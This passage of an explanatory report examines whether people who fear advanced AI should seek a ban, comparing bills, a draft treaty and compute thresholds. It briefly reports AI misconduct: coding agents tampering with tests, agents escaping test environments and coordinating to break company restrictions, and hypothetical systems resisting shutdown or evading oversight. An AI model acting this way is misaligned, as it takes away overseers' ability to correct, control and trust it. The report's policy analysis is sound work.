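# Should people who fear advanced AI call for a ban on it?

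## Who fears advanced AI, and what they say they want

The debate over banning advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether governments should forbid companies and laboratories to build AI systems above some level of capability. People on one side say such systems could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Many of them work for the companies that build the systems, a few run those companies, and a good number ask for something well short of a ban. Critics reply that anyone who believes in the danger should demand a halt.

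In September 2026 a mass audience began asking why people would build a technology that they say could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The panic began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked there for four months after a longer spell at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Coxon wrote in a post on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced part of the post. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views, and complained that the post left the public unsure what to do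 next.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also held that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought heading off a worldwide race might one day take drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

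The episode was unusual because current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Within a day, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

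There is little evidence that all this was marketing, though some readers took it that way because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. The belief is also much older than the share sale. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* traces it to papers that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing by 2008, when no company stood to gain from them. Even a sincere belief can be wrong, and it can also suit a company that would like regulation to burden its rivals.

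In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Critics quoted in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) objected that a pause would give China an advantage. No pause followed, and Musk later said he had never expected one (Mollman, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, 2023). In May, more than 350 people, some of whom had also signed the March letter, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had not signed the March letter, signed this statement, and Fortune (2023) noted that it left out the contentious call for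 a pause. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same day, asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology that caused such fear, and suggested that it might be time to slow down.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In this debate, "developers" are the companies that train these models. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before training, these numbers are close to random, and so is the output.

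The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, which was Coxon's field. The developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, and at each point the network guesses what comes next. A program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would improve the guess. The developer repeats this on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the weights come to encode.

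In post-training, which comes next, people or other models score the network's answers. On tasks with a checkable result, such as programming, success earns a high score. The same kind of adjustment then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers don't write the behaviour line by line at any stage, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. Marks wrote that developers have only methods that "nudge" systems towards better behaviour.

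Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and can train it further for a small fraction of the original cost. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file, and closed if the developer keeps the file and gives others access only through a controlled service, or not at all.

An AI agent acts on the world more directly than a model that only answers questions, which acts through its readers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that sends a model a goal and a description of the situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats. Programmers use such agents every day to write code. The worry is about agents that have powerful tools and few checks, and that run for days without supervision.

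### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, so it can happen without anyone meaning harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has described the extreme case, in which an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The reasoning is that a system will do better at almost any long task if it keeps running and has more resources. If people might switch it off, preventing them from doing so becomes a step towards finishing the task. Most actual misalignment is less serious, as when a coding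 agent tampers with a test so that its faulty program passes, and an engineer who notices can correct it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, to cause this, a misaligned system would need to be far better than today's systems at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Marks pointed to recent cases in which models had broken out of secure test environments, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The State of AI notes that Hubinger called the risk from current models low, a caveat most headlines dropped, and that his concern was future systems capable of recursive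 self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

These distinctions matter for any proposed law, because a measure that keeps a model out of the hands of criminals does nothing about a model that its own developer cannot control. Loss of control also doesn't have to end in extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happens. Given that condition, he was confident about the loss of control but much less confident about the deaths.

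### What the published estimates cover

Researchers use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of catastrophe from AI. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of control. Press reports often list the numbers together as though everyone meant the same thing. The figures for Amodei and Musk in the table come from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Hinton's come, in order of date, from NDTV's *10-20% Chance*; The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*; 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with the *Guardian*; and the headline of Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026).

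| Who | When | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI | by September 2025 | as high as 20% | "p(doom)", not further defined | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | next 30 years |
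| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10%, as a "not unreasonable" estimate | human extinction | none attached to the figure |
| Geoffrey Hinton | mid-October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades |
| Geoffrey Hinton | late October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | none in the headline |

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are not comparable, so the higher number is not necessarily the gloomier forecast. Amodei was answering a question about his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and his phrase could cover many outcomes in which most people survive. He also set no deadline. Hubinger's statement is the most exact and the most alarming of these because he named both the event and the decade. It was a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

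Hinton's estimates of the risk are harder to make sense of. In the September interview with the BBC, he said that putting it at only 1% would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), another Chinese report. He added that the danger, which he once placed 30 to 50 years off, might now be ten years away or less. Six weeks later, a headline quoted him giving 1%. Perhaps the two numbers referred to different events. He has called such estimates gut feelings, and told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a reasonable use of a number, but if an argument for a ban succeeds at a 10% risk and fails at 1%, Hinton's estimates cannot settle whether it succeeds.

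Other experts' estimates vary much more widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear war. The closest thing to a broad sample is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's number is not unusual within the field, though no one can check any of these estimates against experience.

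### What the different groups ask for

Here, a safety advocate is anyone who publicly argues that advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe and that people should handle it accordingly. Safety advocates want quite different things, which this report describes using the terms "ban", "pause" and "pacing". A ban is a legal prohibition on developing AI above a stated threshold, with no fixed end date, though a government may lift it once certain conditions hold. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development without necessarily stopping it.

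Company leaders mostly ask for AI development to be paced. In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of very powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If he means "inevitable" literally, he does not see a permanent ban as an option. By September he was calling for a slowdown so that the frontier would advance "at a safe pace", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic's policy chief added that the government should require tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones, and should stop the sale of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Anthropic's stated aims therefore include reaching the benefits safely and keeping democracies ahead, as well as avoiding disaster. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive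 and chief scientist, want an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety work and society can keep up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fears control by a handful of companies and governments, and presents wide access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against it in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

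Staff at the same companies share much of this. More than a thousand of them, along with several founders, signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down later. They say they want those means to work before they are needed. Individual employees have gone further. Some at OpenAI joined the September calls to slow development, and Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions" instead of just carrying on with their work.

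Independent researchers also disagree. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, wants developers to prove a frontier system safe before release, much as drug companies must. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, also records his view that AI cannot really be stopped and that its value in science, medicine and education is too great to refuse. He wants human control to grow as fast as capability does. Yudkowsky has argued for years that almost any attempt to build superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, and he wants an international halt. These categories are loose. Christiano, for example, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in the week of Coxon's resignation, citing a risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

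Critics say that people who fear advanced AI should, to be consistent, call for a ban on it. Campaign groups come closest to doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. PauseAI, a protest movement, seeks a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Both groups put survival and human control first, and leave open the possibility of building the technology one day.

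Legislators have only begun to take positions. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) instead describes him as working on legislation to pause AI development. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", but that remark doesn't commit him to any particular law. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament called for a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. If these statements share an aim, it is to keep companies from making decisions about the technology alone.

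People can also want a stop without fearing extinction. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should stop developing heavily equipped, unsupervised agents. He expects they would lose almost no revenue by stopping, and suggests that Congress may have to step in.

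## What a ban on advanced AI would prohibit

People who call for a ban on advanced AI can mean very different laws, and a training run that is legal under one proposal can be forbidden under another. The statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 is a single sentence about superintelligence. The bill that Senator Sanders introduced in September 2026 includes prison terms and a new government department. A draft treaty from November 2025 would limit how many AI chips anyone may connect without supervision.

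### One training run under four kinds of rule

Suppose a developer wants to train a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. These proposals usually measure hardware in Nvidia H100 chips. Ten thousand H100s, working at about half their top speed, would finish the run in roughly two months.

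If a ban sets its threshold below this figure, the developer is not allowed to start. The ban applies even if the developer improves its safeguards, and it has no end date.

A pause also stops the training run, but it is meant to end. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the signatories also wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not stop on their own. Other pauses end with an event, such as the adoption of safety rules, and if that event never happens, the developer is no better off than under a ban.

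Pacing would allow the run, but later or in smaller steps. For example, a regulator might limit each new model to twice the training computation of the developer's last one. A developer whose last model took 10²⁵ operations would then have to train two intermediate models before attempting this run.

A licensing regime forbids an activity unless an authority permits it case by case. The developer submits plans or test results, and the regulator approves or refuses the run. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from 2025, comes fairly close to a licensing regime. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody may deploy an advanced system without first meeting duties that include giving the government detailed information about it, and each day of violation carries a penalty of at least $1 million. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the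 bill's threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not cover the example run.

These categories overlap, since a regulator can impose a ban by refusing every licence, and a ban with generous exemptions works much like licensing. A policy's threshold and its standard for approval usually matter more than what it is called.

### A prohibition with two conditions

Under the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, the prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

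The prohibition covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system in the laboratory. It does not cover today's frontier models as such. The example run would be legal unless it was going to produce a superintelligence, and the statement gives no numerical threshold or test for determining this.

The scientific condition would be hard to meet. A developer's own confidence would not be enough, and neither would evidence that a system is harmless but impossible to correct, because the signatories ask for control as well as safety. "Broad" presumably means less than unanimous, but researchers' estimates of the risk differ so much that a consensus looks far off.

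The condition about public support has little to do with extinction. Voters could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because it would take their jobs or give one company too much power. The statement doesn't specify whose support counts or how to measure it. Gaps like these are normal in a petition and probably helped it attract signatures. They also mean that two signers could disagree about whether a particular training run should go ahead.

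### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI, which may be why press reports have described it as both a ban and a pause.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its cognitive capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

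The cognitive definition seems to have narrowed by the time the sponsors released the full text. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it now covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also uses "exceeds" and doesn't mention matching human performance. The 2025 evaluation bill defines superintelligence more strictly. In the text that ETO AGORA reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system qualifies only if it has, or could easily acquire, every characteristic on a list.

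Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, instead describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because a flat ban on systems that can deceive people would cover products now on sale. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

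It is similarly unclear whether the bill would ban systems that resist being switched off or only require the removal of that ability. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems that subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would prohibit. But according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that the system itself could remain.

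The pause is easier to apply. It would start immediately and cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train, so the example run would have to stop. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing regime would then replace it. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

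The condition for ending the pause is administrative, so an efficient government might meet it within a year or two even if no one had learned how to align a superintelligence. A government that disliked AI or the new department could leave posts empty and keep the pause going indefinitely. The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so it would last until Congress changed the law.

Individuals who broke these rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

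### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far beyond that of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft sets numerical limits. It treats unauthorised work that exceeds them as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

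The main limits are these:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no one may carry out the training run.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** the developer needs no permission.
- **Further training of models that predate the treaty:** no more than 10²³ FLOP.
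- **Chip clusters with more than the capacity of 16 H100s:** owners must keep them in declared, monitored facilities, and governments have 120 days to bring existing clusters into line.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Their owner could therefore do small experiments, but a prohibited run would be very slow. The example run would take a century. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

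A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit training runs of a size that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The drafters want the limit this low to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

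The treaty restricts training, so it would mostly leave people free to use existing AI models. Many of these models are open-weight, and the drafters concede that no one could stop people from using them. The treaty limits further training to 10²³ FLOP to prevent large improvements to existing models.

The head of the treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but the United States or China could veto any exemption. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and provides for inspection and enforcement. The drafters expect that the halt could last for decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. They describe their numbers as guesses.

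### Compute and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a legal line based on what a system can do, while a compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training it. The Sanders–Casar bill uses a capability threshold for its ban and a compute threshold for its pause. The MIRI draft starts with a capability definition but relies almost entirely on compute thresholds.

Capability is closer to what people fear, but developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. A ban based purely on a capability threshold would therefore identify a superintelligence only after someone had built one. If the people who fear extinction are right, that may be too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

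A developer can calculate compute in advance. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³), or 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors can check this figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. But a compute threshold will stop some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

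Applying both kinds of threshold to the example run gives quite different results:

| Proposal | Line | The 5 × 10²⁵ run | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | superintelligence, with no number | legal unless it would produce superintelligence | scientific consensus and public support |
| Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | more than 10²⁶ operations | outside the rules | no end condition; the rules are a standing regime |
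| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | 10²⁵ operations or more | stops at once | a staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | superintelligence, by capability | legal under the ban unless it would produce superintelligence | nothing; the ban is permanent |
| MIRI draft agreement | more than 10²⁴ operations | forbidden, barring an exemption | a long record of success in alignment, among other conditions |

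It seems sensible to use compute to decide who must stop or ask permission before training, and tests to decide what happens afterwards. The Sanders–Casar bill would do something like this if the new department wrote good rules. Without them, the bill's permanent ban would depend on recognising a superintelligence after it had been built.

### How a fixed compute limit erodes

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold, but faster chips do not, because the threshold limits the number of operations regardless of speed. Suppose that each year developers learn to reach the same performance with a third of the operations. After one year, a training run of fixed size would achieve what originally took three times as many operations. After two years the multiple would be nine, and after three it would be 27. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years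 a limit of *C* operations allows the performance that originally required *C × gᵗ* operations.

Three years into the MIRI agreement, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency. That is about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and well above the line at which Sanders and Casar would pause development today. To keep the limit equally strict, the coalition would have to cut it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The chip rule has the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that the cluster size inspectors need to watch would shrink threefold every year. After three years, 16 H100s would become about 0.6 of a single chip. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of why they want to restrict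 research on algorithms.

The drafters take the threefold rate from an estimate in Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It is probably still the best average to use, but it is more than two years old and describes a period when AI did much less of the work of AI research. The current rate could easily be higher. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain would multiply the limit's effective value by 27, while a twofold gain would multiply it by 8 and a fivefold gain by 125. A model with 27 times the effective training is not necessarily 27 times as capable or as dangerous.

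Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule would fall behind after a discovery like that. The MIRI draft partly allows for this by letting the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

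### Cases the definitions handle badly

The frontier models of late 2026 may already be superintelligences under the wording that Sanders and Casar first published, because "match or exceed" human performance doesn't specify which human. These models are better than a typical adult at programming, mathematics, translation and many other cognitive tasks, which is surely a broad range, but they still fall short of the best specialists in some fields. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a human. Roll Call says superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI, but the early wording only requires a system to match humans,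 so it would probably prohibit Astra if the model does qualify as AGI.

The later wording makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A court would still need a list of domains and a human to compare the model with, and a model that beats the average person in most domains may beat experts in only a few. The sponsors probably do not want to destroy every current frontier model. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The MIRI draft is clearer. Under it, current models are not superintelligences, because they are very unlikely to be able to destroy humanity. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another one at that scale.

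A specialised scientific model that predicts the shapes of proteins might take 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would far exceed any human, but at only one kind of task, so it would not meet the cognitive definition in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would also fall below the threshold for the pause. The MIRI draft would forbid the training run unless the developer obtained a medical exemption. If the model could also design new proteins, however, it might help someone make a biological weapon. That ability is on the Sanders–Casar bill's list of precursors, so a law against superintelligence could outlaw a narrow research tool that the pause would allow.

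A small model can also gain much of a large model's skill through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the large model's answers. This takes far less computation than training the large model did. If the small model takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the example run, the pause would not apply to it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve the run and could reject the method, but nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP. The draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating the large model's answers appears not to count. Lawmakers could include it, but inspectors would then have to trace where the training text came from, and much of the text online now comes from AI.

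A team of agents is probably the hardest case for a compute threshold. A thousand agents could run on a model just below the legal limit. Since this involves no new training, the team adds nothing to the compute counted toward the limit, yet it may accomplish far more than one agent by dividing up the work and checking the results. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. A capability definition could cover such a team if a court treated it as one system.

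Scher and colleagues intend their limits to take effect before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, they acknowledge, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. They published the draft in November 2025, and after another year of rapid progress, rules that only restrict training may already be too weak.

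### What "all advanced AI" can mean

None of these proposals would ban everything people might reasonably call advanced AI. A ban on every system that outperforms people would include chess programs and protein models, which hardly anyone wants to prohibit. A ban on every dangerous system would need a test that could identify those systems before they are trained, and no such test exists. A government also couldn't remove all the advanced AI that people already have, because copies of open-weight models are on private computers around the world.

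A law could realistically forbid new general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Someone would need the power to lower that limit as algorithms improved and to exempt useful specialised systems. The law would also need separate rules for distillation and for large teams of agents, and perhaps limits on research. The October 2025 signatories also called for a prohibition, but they committed themselves to much less than this.

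A critic who says that frightened people should demand a halt to all advanced AI therefore also has to define which systems count as advanced. A new model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ operations) would be illegal under the MIRI draft without an exemption, but Sanders and Casar's pause would not cover it.

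## The argument that fear of extinction commits a person to a ban

Critics and safety advocates could agree on which systems count as advanced and still disagree about whether someone who fears those systems has to want them banned. People usually state the argument in a line or two. The headline of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is nearly a complete version. Such short versions are hard to assess because they skip the steps people disagree about. Defenders of AI development have the same complaint about the case for fear. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of destroying the world, yet "there is no standard argument to respond to".

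### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for a ban runs as follows:

1. The advocate thinks there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. Building more capable systems raises that chance.
3. No known method will make those systems safe in time.
4. The benefits of building them do not justify the risk.
5. A ban is an available way to reduce the risk.
6. So the advocate should seek a ban.

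Premise 1 describes what the advocate believes, while premises 2 to 5 describe the world. If premise 5 is true and the advocate doesn't believe it, the advocate is mistaken about policy but not inconsistent. A critic who alleges inconsistency has to show that the advocate accepts all five premises. Hinton, for example, accepts the first but seems to reject the fourth and fifth, since he thinks that AI is too valuable to refuse and that nobody can really stop it.

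"Substantial" needs to be quantified, because published estimates of the risk run from about 1% to nearly 100%, and people disagree about how much risk would justify stopping. Premise 2 leaves open whether the added danger comes from training a model, publishing its weights, or giving it tools and letting it run unsupervised. The premise could also be true of the industry but false of a single company, if rivals would build the same systems a few months later.

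Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence supports premise 3, although he did not say there would never be one. "In time" means before somebody builds the system, so slower development might make the premise false even without a ban. Premise 4 requires weighing cures and prosperity against lives, including the lives of people nobody has consulted.

Premise 5 raises the questions of whether states would obey a ban and whether anyone would use the extra time well. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay hostile to the safety movement, denies that going slower would bring more care or better decisions. Its only exception is Yudkowsky's idea of waiting for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. The essay's claim seems too strong, since extra months would at least let researchers study one generation of models before the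 next arrives. But governments might not act on what researchers learn.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a ban is better than the alternatives. If licensing would reduce the risk almost as much and preserve most of the benefits, someone could accept all five premises and still prefer licensing.

A person can also find every premise plausible and doubt the conclusion without making a logical error. An advocate who is 80% sure of each of premises 2 to 5, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A ban might still be worth having at those odds, since the stakes are so high.

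### Stopping, supporting a ban, and campaigning for one

"Seek a ban" can mean at least three things: to stop building advanced AI oneself, to support a law that stops everyone from building it, or to make such a law one's main public demand.

Coxon's resignation shows that quitting AI work, supporting a ban and proposing one are separate steps. He stopped building AI when he left Anthropic, and he has given guarded support to a law by saying that a temporary ban may eventually be necessary. But he did not propose one in his famous post, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She also noted that he named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign.

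The case for stopping work depends on whether a person's own work adds to the danger, so a philosophy professor who trains no models has nothing to stop. The case for supporting a ban depends on premise 5 and has little to do with the supporter's job. The head of a company could want a law that closes every frontier laboratory, including their own, and keep working until it passes. The case for campaigning for a ban depends on a judgement about politics. Someone who would vote for a ban tomorrow might still spend every working day on a bill to require safety tests, because only that bill has a chance of passing.

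A company can also pause its own most dangerous work without supporting a ban on everyone's. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The spokesperson also asked for industry-wide policies, which could mean something much weaker than a ban.

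### What critics mean by hypocrisy

Critics who call safety advocates hypocrites may mean that the advocates hold contradictory beliefs, act in ways that do not serve their stated aim, or do not believe what they say. Each charge requires different evidence.

In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs accuses people who fear AI of holding contradictory beliefs, including the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Anyone who meant that literally and also demanded that humanity prevent superintelligence would be contradicting themselves. But most people who say it probably mean that superintelligence will come unless governments act together, which is consistent with asking governments to act. Amodei's view in January that powerful AI was inevitable is also consistent with his call in September to slow it down, since people often try to delay things they cannot prevent.

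The charge that actions do not serve a stated aim is about results. If a developer says it wants to reduce the risk of extinction and then trains a model that increases that risk, it has acted against its own aim, even if everyone who works there is sincere. To defend itself, it would have to show that its work lowers the risk overall.

Whether people are insincere depends on what they privately think. The best evidence includes what they said before they had money at stake, what they tell colleagues, and what they have given up. An executive who thinks the danger is imaginary and warns of it only to attract investors is insincere. But that executive's beliefs may be consistent, and the warnings may be a very effective way to attract investors.

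### Newport's dilemma

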